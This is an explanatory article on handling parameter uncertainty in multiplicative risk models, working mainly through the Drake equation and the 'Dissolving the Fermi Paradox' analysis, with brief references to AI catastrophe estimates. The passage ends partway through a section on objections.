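# Parameter uncertainty in multiplicative risk models, from the Drake equation to AI catastrophe estimates

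## How a chain of uncertain factors is multiplied and summarized

A multiplicative risk model multiplies several factors, such as rates, fractions or conditional probabilities, to produce an estimate. Analysts build one when they cannot observe what they want to estimate, usually because it is very rare or has never happened, but know something about the conditions it would require. The best-known example is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe has the same form, and so do many calculations in reactor safety.

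Multiplying the factors is trivial when each is a single number, but not when their values are uncertain. If a factor might be 1% or 50%, the analyst has to choose how to represent it in the calculation, and that choice can change the answer by an order of magnitude or more.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of a model's factors, taking the model's form as given. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about that form, including which steps exist, what order they come in, and whether "and" or "or" joins them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) makes much the same distinction, under the names parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. The methods in this section deal only with parameter uncertainty, so an analyst can treat every factor with great care and still get a worthless answer because a step is missing.

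### Counts and probabilities

Some of these models output a count, such as the expected number of civilizations in a galaxy or of accidents in a year. A count can be any number from zero upwards. Other models output the probability that every step in a chain happens. They multiply step probabilities, each of which is the probability that one step happens given that all earlier steps have happened. The product can never exceed the smallest step probability.

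People often want to know whether there are any civilizations at all, and finding that probability from an expected count takes one more calculation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) give the conversion in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. If N is the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy, the probability that there are none is very nearly e^(-N). An expected count of 1 therefore leaves a 37% chance of zero.

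Uncertainty about N complicates this. Suppose N is equally likely to be 0.01 or 20. The average is about 10, which gives a chance of finding nothing, e^(-10), of less than one in 20,000. Someone who looked only at the average would therefore be almost sure of finding something. But the chance of finding nothing is 99% if N is 0.01 and practically zero if N is 20, so the overall chance is about 50%. The correct procedure is to convert each possible N into a chance of finding nothing and then average those chances. A model that outputs a probability doesn't need this conversion, so lessons from one kind of model may not apply to the other.

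### From single numbers to distributions

A point estimate is a single number used for a factor, with no statement of how uncertain it is. Sandberg and colleagues point out that using point estimates in a calculation implies complete certainty about every factor. Most people who make such calculations would say their numbers are best guesses, but the multiplication leaves out that uncertainty.

The alternative is to give each factor a probability distribution, which describes how likely the analyst considers its possible values. The simplest is the uniform distribution, which treats all values between two limits as equally likely. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide for measurement laboratories from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, recommends it when the analyst knows only a quantity's lower and upper limits.

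That advice works badly for a factor whose plausible values span several orders of magnitude. A uniform distribution between 0.001 and 1 puts less than 1% of its weight below 0.01, so an analyst who meant to express near-total ignorance has in effect ruled out the small values. Two other distributions suit such factors better:

- A log-uniform distribution is one in which the logarithm of the quantity is uniform. Between 0.001 and 1 it gives a third of its weight to each factor of ten: 0.001 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 1. Half its weight lies below 0.032, where the uniform distribution has its halfway point at 0.5.
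- A lognormal distribution is one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It has a single peak and a long tail to the right.

A product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. *Fat Tails and Black Swans* (2021) cites this standard result for processes that only multiply random factors. If the factors are independent lognormals, their product is exactly lognormal for any number of factors.

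### Monte Carlo simulation

Once every factor has a distribution, the output has one too, but a formula for it exists only in simple cases. The usual way round this is Monte Carlo simulation. For a product, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a distribution for each factor. Where factors depend on one another, choose a joint distribution for them.
2. Draw one value at random for each factor.
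3. Multiply the drawn values and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically thousands or millions.
5. Sort the recorded outputs and calculate whatever summaries are of interest.

OIML groups this work into three stages, formulation, propagation and summarizing, and notes that only formulation requires knowledge of the subject. The other two are computation. It also warns against reading "simulation" to mean that a random physical process is under study. Each draw is one set of values that the factors might have, given what the analyst knows, and the random numbers are only a convenient way to cover the possibilities.

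The error in the average of the recorded outputs shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, so one more correct decimal digit requires a hundred times as many draws. EPA advises analysts to use more draws than they think necessary, to repeat the simulation with fresh random numbers, and to check that both the mean and the tails of the output have stabilized. EPA also notes that analysts usually know least about the tails of their input distributions, a gap in knowledge that more draws do not fill.

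### Four ways to summarize the output

A simulation may leave the analyst with a million numbers, and most readers want one. Four candidates recur in this field.

The arithmetic mean, also called the expected value and written E[X], is the sum of the outputs divided by their number. The median is the value that half of the outputs fall below. Making the largest output ten times larger raises the mean but does not change the median.

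The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm. For two numbers, it is the square root of their product, so 1% and 10% have a geometric mean of about 3.2% and an arithmetic mean of 5.5%. Very small values lower the geometric mean sharply. If the 1% is replaced with one in a million, the geometric mean falls to about 0.03%, while the arithmetic mean only drops to about 5%. A single output of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero.

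Taking the geometric mean of probabilities can give an event and its opposite probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If two estimates of an event's probability are 10% and 90%, their geometric mean is 30%. The same estimates imply probabilities of 90% and 10% that the event won't happen, and the geometric mean of those is also 30%. The geometric mean of odds avoids this problem. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1-p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. For 10% and 90%, the odds are 1/9 and 9, their geometric mean is 1, and the resulting probability is 50%. When probabilities are small, they almost equal the odds, so the two methods give similar results. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the example of 1% and 10%, for which both methods give about 3.2%.

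The mean and median of a multiplicative model's output can differ greatly, so it matters which one is reported. In a symmetric bell curve they are equal. In a lognormal distribution, the median equals the geometric mean, and the mean is larger by a factor of e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the variable's natural logarithm. This factor is 1.6 when s is 1 and 90 when s is 3.

### Two rules for products

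The mean of a product of two factors X and Y obeys the rule

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + cov(X,Y)

where cov(X,Y), the covariance, is positive if the two factors tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Independent factors have a covariance of zero, so for them the mean of the product is simply the product of the means. This extends to any number of independent factors.

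Suppose an analyst has used the mean of each factor as its point estimate, and now replaces those estimates with independent distributions that have the same means. Under the rule, the mean of the output stays the same, though the simulation also shows the output's spread and median. If the mean does change, either the original point estimates were not means or the factors are not independent. EPA similarly advises analysts to report the point estimate beside the simulated distribution, and says that a major difference between the two usually comes from a fundamental change in data or methods.

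In a chain of step probabilities, the covariance term reflects whether the analyst's errors about different factors go together. It does not reflect whether one event makes the next more likely, because each step probability is already conditional on the earlier steps. One unknown, such as the competence of a plant's operators, may raise or lower several failure rates at once, so an analyst who learned that the first rate was higher than expected would raise the estimate for the second. EPA warns that such dependence can change the output significantly, particularly at its upper end, and asks analysts to try a range of assumptions when they lack the data to measure it.

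The geometric mean of a product is always the product of the factors' geometric means, even when the factors are correlated. This is because logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even if the terms are correlated.

The median of a product does not generally equal the product of the factors' medians. Two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 each have a median of 0.5, but their product has a median of about 0.19, not 0.25.

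### Six steps at 10% or 90%

For example, an analyst might think each of the six steps in a chain has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with even odds between the two, and treat the steps as independent. There are then 2^6 = 64 equally likely combinations. The product depends only on how many steps are at 90%, so it has seven possible values.

| Steps at 90% | Product | Combinations out of 64 | Share of draws | Share of the mean |
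|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0009% | 6 | 9.4% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.0081% | 15 | 23.4% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.073% | 20 | 31.3% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.66% | 15 | 23.4% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 6 | 9.4% | 35.4% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 1 | 1.6% | 53.1% |

Each step has a mean of 50%, so the mean of the product is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. The geometric mean of each step is 30%, the square root of 0.1 × 0.9, so the geometric mean of the product is 0.3^6, or about 0.073%. The median, shown in the middle row of the table, is also 0.073%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.074%. The mean is about 21 times as large as each of the other three.

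The last two columns explain the gap. In 57 of the 64 combinations, or 89% of draws, the product falls below the mean. The combination with every step at 90% gives a risk of 53%, and it supplies over half of the 1.6% mean even though it has only a 1-in-64 chance of being drawn. The seven combinations with at least five steps at 90%, including that one, supply nearly nine tenths of the mean.

The example also shows that the geometric mean of odds does not follow a product rule. For one step, the odds of 1/9 and 9 have a geometric mean of 1, which is a probability of 50%. An analyst who summarized each step this way and then multiplied would get 0.5^6, or 1.6%. An analyst with the same beliefs and formula who multiplied first and then summarized would get 0.07%.

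The gap between the mean and the most probable product widens as the chain gets longer. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page based on a 1990 tutorial by the physicist Sidney Redner, gives general formulas for factors that take one of two values. In this example, the formulas give a mean that is (5/3)^N times the most probable product after N steps, or about 21 times after six steps and 460 times after twelve. Young (2009), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes on random products, explains that as factors accumulate, extreme outcomes become exponentially rarer but also exponentially larger. His illustration is a stock that doubles in a year with probability 3/8 and halves with probability 5/8. Its average value grows by a sixteenth each year, but after 30 years an investor has only about a one-in-nine chance of having at least broken even.

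Estimating a mean by simulation is difficult when rare outcomes contribute most of it, as Clark University's page also explains. In the six-step example, about one in five simulations of 100 draws would include no case in which all six steps are high. Those simulations would put the mean at 0.74% on average, less than half its true value, and nothing in their output would show that the case was missing. With 10,000 draws, the typical error in the mean falls to about 4% of its value, though the median settles after far fewer draws.

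Replacing the seven outcomes with a smooth lognormal curve is also unsafe. A lognormal with the same average logarithm and spread has the right median, but its mean is 2.7% instead of 1.6%, and it puts about 0.4% of its weight on "probabilities" above 100%. The general reason, according to Young, is that the bell-curve approximation to the sum of logarithms is good near the centre but poor in the tails, which determine the mean. A lognormal could at least describe counts and rates, which can exceed 1.

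The assumption of independence matters even more. If the six step probabilities all depend on one unknown, so that they are either all 10% or all 90% with even odds, the mean of the product rises from 1.6% to 26.6%. This is because the chance that all six are 90%, which makes the product 53%, rises from one in 64 to one in two. The geometric mean stays at 0.07%. A table that listed each step's distribution separately would be the same in both cases.

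### A distribution over a probability

In the six-step example, the analyst gave even odds to a step's probability being 10% or 90%. This is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the value of a probability. If a probability already expresses uncertainty, it is not obvious what being uncertain about it adds.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, separate two meanings of "probability". They use "frequency" for how often something happens over many trials and reserve "probability" for a state of knowledge. Someone unsure what fraction of 10,000 tosses of a bent coin will come up heads can express that uncertainty as a curve over the possible fractions. The probability of heads on the next toss is then the mean of the curve. For an event that can happen only once, they imagine taking the same course of action many times and ask how often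 the event would follow. The spread of the curve can also represent disagreement among experts. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes it as common in that field for one expert to say 15% where another says 80%.

The curve holds more information than its mean. For example, one coin may be known with certainty to be fair, while another is bent and has either a 10% or a 90% chance of heads, with both equally likely. Each coin has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, so the difference doesn't matter to someone betting on that toss alone. But the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 41% for the bent one, because a first head is evidence that the bent coin favours heads. A few dozen tosses would also reveal whether the bent coin favours heads or tails, while no number of tosses would change the mind of someone certain that the first coin is fair.

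## The Drake equation with distributions in place of single numbers

The astronomer Frank Drake wrote his equation in 1961 while he was planning a meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, the first conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He meant it to organize the discussion more than to produce a figure. Its usual form is

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

where N is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that people on Earth could detect or contact. The seven factors are:

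- R, the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year
- f_p, the fraction of stars that have planets
- n_e, the number of habitable planets in each system that has planets
- f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins
- f_i, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence develops
- f_c, the fraction of intelligent civilizations that become detectable
- L, the average number of years for which such a civilization stays detectable

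The product of the first six factors is the number of detectable civilizations that appear each year. Multiplying it by L gives the number present at any one time, just as a town with 100 births a year and a life expectancy of 80 has about 8,000 residents. Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011), in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*, calculate that Drake's 1961 values imply one new civilization every thousand years. If each lasts 10,000 years, the galaxy holds ten at a time. With more recent values, the rate is about one every 14 years and N is 700. They also point out that f_l, f_i and f_c are each a probability conditional on the step before it. That part of the equation is therefore a chain of probabilities, although the whole equation gives a count.

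The Fermi paradox is older than the Drake equation. At lunch in Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so even a modest chance of intelligent life at each one implies many civilizations. By most published estimates, a civilization could settle the whole galaxy in around ten million years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations.

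Many people explain the silence by supposing that other civilizations hide, or that they destroy themselves before they can travel. Sandberg and colleagues object that either explanation would have to hold for almost every civilization. If 99% of a very large number of civilizations destroyed themselves, many would still be left to find.

Most people who have used the equation gave each factor a single number. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Introduction to the Statistical Drake Equation* (2010) quotes an example from Carl Sagan's book *Cosmos*. Sagan used a variant of the equation to estimate that technical civilizations had arisen at some time on a billion planets in the galaxy. He then tried two values for the share of a planet's lifetime during which such a civilization exists. The galaxy would hold about ten civilizations today if that share were one part in a hundred million,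 and millions if it were one part in a hundred.

Published estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million. The historian Steven Dick complained that perhaps no other equation in science had produced values differing by eight orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues argue instead that this range is far too narrow to reflect scientists' uncertainty, and that its narrowness creates the Fermi paradox.

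### Earlier models with distributions

Claudio Maccone put probability distributions into the equation before Sandberg and colleagues did. In *The Statistical Drake Equation* (2008), he replaced each factor with a uniform distribution and approximated the product with a lognormal one. The Defense Intelligence Agency document, which reprints his paper, gives an example in which the single numbers multiply to 3,500 civilizations, while the lognormal distribution has a median of about 1,740 and a mean of about 4,590. The document calls the mean the really important value and concludes that the statistical version should raise hopes of finding another civilization.

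That conclusion is a mistake. Maccone's factors are independent and keep their original means, so the mean of their product is still exactly 3,500. The extra thousand or so civilizations come from the lognormal approximation, which fits badly in the upper tail. Maccone's ranges are also narrow. For example, he lets f_l vary only between about 33% and 67%. With inputs like these, the chance that N is below 1 is less than one in a thousand, so adding distributions does not weaken the Fermi paradox.

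Glade and colleagues treated the appearances of civilizations as random, independent events. Under that assumption, the number of civilizations alive at a given time follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the Drake product, N. This justifies using e^(-N) as the chance that there are none. The spread of this distribution comes from chance and would remain even if astronomers knew N exactly. If they knew that N was 10, the actual number would usually be within three or four of 10, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be one in 22,000.

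Forgan (2008), in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, also criticized the reliance on averages. He simulated galaxies star by star, gave some stars planets and some planets life, and let disasters set that life back or wipe it out. He ran 100 galaxies for each of three hypotheses about how life arises and spreads. However, he assumed Earth was typical and centred the biological factors on its history, so his results also leave out most of the uncertainty about those factors. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the earlier researchers wanted to make the equation more precise and did not apply their conclusions directly to the Fermi paradox.

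### Nine factors between 0 and 0.2

Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy model of a galaxy with 100 billion stars. The probability that intelligent life arises at any one star is the product of nine independent factors. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value in that range equally likely.

An analyst who used point estimates would set each factor to 0.1, the middle of its range. The product is one in a billion, so the expected number of civilizations among 100 billion stars is 100. The chance that there are none is then about e^(-100), or 3.7 × 10^-44, which would make an empty sky very hard to explain.

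"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then draws the nine factors at random many times. The expected number of civilizations is still 100, since the factors are independent and keep their means. But the chance of an empty galaxy is 21.45%, more than 42 orders of magnitude higher than the point estimates implied.

The two methods give the same average N but different chances of an empty galaxy because N varies so much from draw to draw. It can be as high as 51,200, if all nine factors are 0.2, or arbitrarily close to zero, and its median is about 9. In 18% of draws N is above 100, and those draws supply 87% of the mean. The galaxy is almost never empty in these draws, but they lower the overall chance of an empty galaxy only in proportion to their number, even when N is 10,000. In about a quarter of draws N is below 1, and these draws produce most of the empty galaxies.

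The simulation averages e^(-N) over the draws, while the point estimates give e^(-N) at the average N. A general theorem, Jensen's inequality, relates the two:

E[e^(-N)] ≥ e^(-E[N])

The inequality holds because e^(-N) is a convex function, which means a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. The two sides are equal only when N is certain. So if two people agree on the expected number of civilizations but only one is certain of N, the other must give a higher probability to there being none. The inequality doesn't specify how much higher. The difference is too small to matter in Maccone's example, but it changes the conclusion in the toy model.

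Scott Alexander, in *SSC Journal Club* (2018), gives a simpler illustration, which he credits to a commenter. Suppose God flipped a coin and made ten billion alien civilizations if it came up heads, and none if it came up tails. The expected number is five billion, so someone who knew only that figure would be astonished to see an empty sky, even though the chance of seeing one is 50%.

A model whose output is already a single probability does not have this effect.

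### Resampling the literature

The toy model's ranges are invented. For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues used two methods. In the first, they collected dozens of published calculations and separated them into estimates of each factor. They then resampled across sources, building artificial estimates of N by picking a value of R from one publication, a value of f_p from another, and so on, and multiplying the seven values.

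Taken at face value, most of the published calculations imply a paradox. In 64% of them N is above 100, which would make an empty galaxy about as improbable as in the point-estimate version of the toy model. The resampled estimates also look optimistic, with a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of them are below 1. To check whether a few outliers were responsible for that 30%, the authors repeated the analysis on random redraws of the data, which gave a bootstrap interval of 27% to 52%.

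They treat the 30% as the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Strictly, they should have averaged e^(-N) over the distribution of N, but they checked and found that the two figures differ by only about 1% here.

The resampled distribution also has a lower tail that spans more than 30 orders of magnitude. In 10% of cases N is below 10^-10, or less than one civilization per ten billion galaxies, which the authors take to mean that humanity is alone in the observable universe. The 10% figure is itself very uncertain, with an interval from 0.2% to 20%.

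The lowest published estimate of N in their collection is 0.0003, nowhere near that low. The tail comes from combining figures that did not appear together in the original calculations, such as one author's very low figure for the origin of life and another's very low figure for intelligence. An author who is pessimistic about one factor may be optimistic about another, or may hesitate to publish an absurdly small answer. Resampling removes any such link between the factors.

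### The authors' own distributions

For the second method, Sandberg and colleagues chose a distribution for each factor to represent current scientific knowledge. They call the result a simple sketch. The table gives each distribution with its median and mean.

| Factor | Distribution | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, stars formed per year | log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 10 | 21 |
| f_p, stars with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
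| n_e, habitable planets per system | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| f_l, habitable planets with life | calculated from a lognormal rate | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| f_i, planets with life that develop intelligence | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| f_c, civilizations that become detectable | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| L, years detectable | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion | 1 million | 543 million |

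In the simulation, the mean of N was 27 million, higher than a typical optimist's estimate, but the median was 0.32. N was below 1 in 52% of draws and below 10^-10 in 38%.

The means in the last column multiply to about 28 million, so an analyst who used them as point estimates would have got nearly the same expected number of civilizations as the simulation, and would have been certain that the galaxy was inhabited. Using the medians, which multiply to 2,000, would have led to the same conclusion, because the probability of an empty galaxy would be e^(-2000), which is also effectively zero.

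Lumina, a software company, rebuilt the model in its own program, and its article *Where is everybody?* helps explain the enormous mean. N is above 100 million in only 1.9% of the rebuilt model's draws, but those draws account for over 90% of the mean. In most of them, civilizations last for billions of years and no earlier factor in the equation is very small.

Lumina puts the chance that N is below 1 at 48% rather than 52%, and could not find the reason for the difference. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The lognormal rate in the rebuilt model has a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, or about 22 orders of magnitude, while Sandberg and colleagues describe a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Using that wider distribution with the other distributions in the table raises the figure to 52%.

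Lumina also tried a more detailed version of the origin-of-life factor, based on ranges for the time, volume and reaction rate involved. This version raised the chance that N is below 1 to 84%. When Lumina instead used the median of every input as a point estimate, N was 10^-66 and the galaxy was certain to be empty, so the distributions made an empty galaxy less likely. This does not contradict Jensen's inequality, which applies only when the point estimate of N is its mean. Adding uncertainty makes an empty galaxy more likely if the best guess is the mean, but not necessarily if it is the median.

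### The origin of life

Of the seven distributions, the one for f_l has by far the most influence. Sandberg and colleagues model the origin of life as a chemical event that happens at random, at some rate λ per unit of volume and time. A planet has a volume V of suitable material and a period t during which the event could occur. The expected number of origins on the planet is λVt, and the chance of at least one is

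f_l = 1 - e^(-λVt)

If λVt is a millionth, about one habitable planet in a million develops life. If it is 10 or 10 billion, practically all of them do.

The paper then considers how uncertain each of the three quantities is. The available time, t, could range from ten million years, if life can begin only during a rare geological episode, to ten billion, an uncertainty of about three orders of magnitude. The paper gives V a range of at least 20 orders of magnitude, because the chemistry might work throughout a large body of water or only in thin films near a source of heat.

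The rate λ is much more uncertain. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses the rate at which bacteria divide as an extremely generous upper limit. The lower end is based on proteins, long chains that must fold into a particular shape. A chain that searched for its shape at random could need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do, but no evolution had taken place before life began. The time needed for such a search grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, so a modest disagreement about how large the first self-copying molecule had to be leads to a disagreement of many orders of magnitude about the rate. The paper's estimate for λVt as a whole spans at least 200 orders of magnitude.

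Sandberg and colleagues give little weight to life's early appearance on Earth as evidence that life starts easily. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers can only exist on planets where life began early enough, however rare such planets are.

They also argue that the first life might not be able to evolve very far. Many biologists think an RNA-based system came before the present one, in which DNA carries genetic information and cells translate it into proteins. Life on other planets may never make this change, or may settle on a genetic system too rigid to produce complex organisms. The authors include this uncertainty in f_l, which they treat as the fraction of planets with life capable of substantial evolution, and leave f_i with the range of 0.001 to 1 found in the literature.

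In the simulation they give λVt a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They say they chose the high median to make their own argument harder. With that median, the average habitable planet has at least one origin of life in half of all draws. Because the distribution is so wide, f_l is either below 1% or above 99% in about 98% of draws. Alexander's coin is therefore a good approximation of the full model, since life arises on nearly all habitable planets in roughly half of the draws and on almost none in most of the others.

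Fixing f_l at 1, so that every habitable planet has life, and keeping the other six distributions lowers the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to only about 10%. Lumina fixed f_l at 16% and got a 17% chance. Sandberg and colleagues instead kept their distribution for f_l and set all the other factors to the most optimistic point estimates in the literature. The chance that N was below 1 was still 41%, and the chance that it was below 10^-10 was 32%.

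The centre of the curve matters much less than its width. If the median rate is ten billion times higher, so that a typical habitable planet produces life about once a year, the chance that N is below 1 falls only from 52% to about 45%, because ten orders of magnitude is small compared with the curve's standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The result therefore depends on whether such a wide distribution is reasonable, which critics dispute.

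The model also assumes that the factors are independent. A nearby gamma-ray burst could sterilize many planets at once, and life might spread from one planetary system to another, so outcomes on different planets could be correlated. The authors tested both possibilities and found only modest effects.

### Updating on the silence

So far the calculation uses none of the evidence from looking for aliens. It gives the probabilities that someone might hold before checking the sky. To include the observation that nobody has turned up, Sandberg and colleagues apply Bayes' rule:

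P(N | no detection) = P(no detection | N) × P(N) / P(no detection)

P(N) is the distribution from the simulation. P(no detection | N), the likelihood, is the chance of detecting nothing for a given value of N. The rule multiplies the weight of each value of N by its likelihood, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. This shifts weight from values of N that would probably have led to a detection to very small values.

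The size of the change depends on what exactly astronomers have failed to see. The authors try four versions:

| Observation | Mean N | Median N | N below 1 | N below 10^-10 | Median f_l | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before updating) | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilization among 1,000 sampled stars | 2.5 million | 0.19 | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
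| No civilization within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 78,000 | 0.0048 | 57% | 42% | 3.1 × 10^-6 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in a survey of other galaxies | 19 million | 1.2 × 10^-15 | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^-19 | 900,000 |
| No settlers have reached this part of the galaxy | 0.072 | 8.1 × 10^-35 | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^-38 | 1 million |

The likelihood of finding no civilizations in a sample of K stars is (1 - N/S)^K, where N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy and S is the number of stars. With 300 billion stars and 27 million civilizations, a search of 1,000 stars would find nothing 91% of the time. A failed search therefore substantially lowers the probability of only the largest values of N. It cuts the mean of N by a factor of ten, because those values contributed most of the mean, but it raises the chance that we are alone by only one percentage point.

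The likelihood of seeing no civilizations in the region around Earth should be e^(-nv), where n is the number of civilizations per unit of volume and v is the volume of a sphere 18 parsecs in radius. The paper prints 1 - e^(-nv), which is the chance that the sphere contains at least one civilization. The error seems to be only in the printed formula, because the mean of N falls in the table, while the wrong likelihood would have made crowded galaxies more probable after seeing nothing.

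The printed formulas for the other two rows have more serious problems. The survey of galaxies looked for civilizations that use most of their galaxy's starlight, but its formula does not contain N. A likelihood that is the same for every N cannot change the relative weights of different values. Lumina noticed this too, and found a more plausible version in the paper's supplement. The reported 66% is at least believable. The paper gives even odds that such civilizations are technically possible, so finding none can at most halve the weight of the inhabited galaxies, which would raise 52% to no more than 68%.

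The 99.6% in the settlement row is harder to accept. The formula in the main text never gives a likelihood below about two thirds, however large N is, so it could raise the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to at most about 62%. The 99.6% must therefore come from some other calculation. Lumina tried a range of settings and could not reproduce it. The authors describe settlement as difficult to fit into the Drake equation, which assumes a steady number of civilizations, and discuss several alternative models in their supplement.

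The reasoning behind a large update is still sound, within limits. If even one long-lived civilization would eventually have spread across the galaxy, an unsettled galaxy is strong evidence that there has never been one. But the paper's range for the probability that we are alone is 53% to 99.6% for the galaxy and 39% to 85% for the observable universe. In both ranges, the lower end is well supported but the upper end is poorly documented.

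The evidence could also be misleading if advanced civilizations never build anything that humans would recognize, or have a shared reason to stay hidden. Sandberg and colleagues represent this with a probability p that the search would have found nothing whatever N is. The likelihood becomes p + (1 - p) × P(no detection | N), and the new distribution is a mixture of the earlier updated distribution and the distribution before updating. The 99.6% in the settlement row falls to about 90% if p is 10%, and to about 67% if p is 50%. Failures that affect each observation independently matter less, because many observations can make up for them.

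Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, estimate the probability of contact instead of the total number of civilizations in the galaxy, which they argue is probably the wrong quantity because most civilizations would be too far away to notice. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it can send and receive signals. For each planet within a chosen distance, they calculate the chance that its signals would have reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which humans have been able to detect them. The probability of contact is 1 minus the chance that no planet's signals arrived in that period.

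Spahn and Teufl varied the model's parameters in a Monte Carlo simulation, assuming that habitable planets are common. The median probability of contact was under 0.42, and under 0.06 when planets typically needed about 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age, as Earth did. So silence might be unsurprising even in a galaxy with many inhabitants. But these figures are medians over possible parameter values. A single probability of contact from the same simulation would be the mean, which a minority of crowded cases could pull well above the median.

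### Why the update falls on the origin of life

Each observation in the table lowers the median of f_l by a factor of between 7 and about 10^37, but never lowers the median of L by much more than half.

The difference comes from how uncertain the factors were to begin with. Learning that a product is smaller than expected means that at least one of its factors is probably smaller, and the estimate of the most uncertain factor can fall the most. If the factors are independent and lognormal, and new evidence lowers the expected logarithm of their product, each factor's share of the reduction is exactly proportional to the variance of its logarithm. In squared orders of magnitude, that variance is 2,500 for λVt and about 5 for L. The rule is only a rough guide here, because L is log-uniform and f_l cannot exceed 1, but it suggests that the estimate for the origin of life should fall by hundreds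 of times as many orders of magnitude as the estimate for the lifetime of civilizations.

This bears on an old argument about humanity's future. Some writers hold that the absence of any sign of aliens implies a "Great Filter", at least one step that almost nothing gets past on the way from lifeless matter to a galaxy-wide civilization. If the filter lies early, for example at the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, but if it lies late, civilizations like ours almost always perish and we should expect to do the same. On that view, each new failure to find aliens makes it slightly more likely that humanity will perish.

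Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence of a late filter. Someone who starts with their distributions and then sees no signs of other civilizations should mostly become more confident that life is rare, and should hardly change their estimate of L, the length of time civilizations last. This doesn't mean that humanity is safe, since L is still uncertain.

The conclusion still holds if lognormal distributions replace the log-uniform ones, but it requires the early factors to be the more uncertain ones. According to the paper, it can fail if the uncertainty about those factors shrinks to less than seven orders of magnitude, close to the eight that L covers. It can also fail if f_c, the fraction of civilizations that become detectable, is radically uncertain.

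## Objections to the Drake result

The fullest critique of the 2018 paper is Fodor's *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fodor argues that the method tends to give low answers and that the result depends on one poorly justified distribution. Other writers have questioned whether the factors are independent, and how to choose a prior (the distribution held before seeing the evidence) when the uncertainty spans dozens of orders of magnitude.

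### Factors that cannot exceed one

Several of Drake's factors are fractions, which can be arbitrarily small but never larger than 1. Fodor argues that each new source of uncertainty therefore extends the range of the estimate downwards. With this method, even an extra way for life to begin would widen the range for f_l and make life look rarer.

A reader of Fodor's essay replied that multiplication is the correct way to calculate the probability that several things all happen. Multiplication also doesn't bias the mean, which stayed very high in the paper's main simulation.

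The same reader pointed out that alternative routes to life should be added together, not multiplied. Suppose a single chemical route has even odds of working on nearly every habitable planet or on almost none. With two independent routes of this kind, the chance that life is rare is 25%, and with five it is 3%. But the routes may not be independent, and if all of them require a long molecule to form by chance, they will probably fail together. Sandberg and colleagues can also answer that their rate λ covers the origin of life by any route, so their distribution should already include the alternatives.

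A related objection is that the number of factors is arbitrary and that, as the following example shows, splitting one factor into two can change the output. Suppose an analyst thinks a fraction f is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and then writes it as a product of smaller steps.

| How the analyst models f | Mean | Median | Chance that f is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uniform factor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
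| Two independent uniform factors | 0.25 | 0.19 | 33% |
| Four independent uniform factors | 0.06 | 0.03 | 80% |
| Two independent factors chosen to reproduce the original f | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

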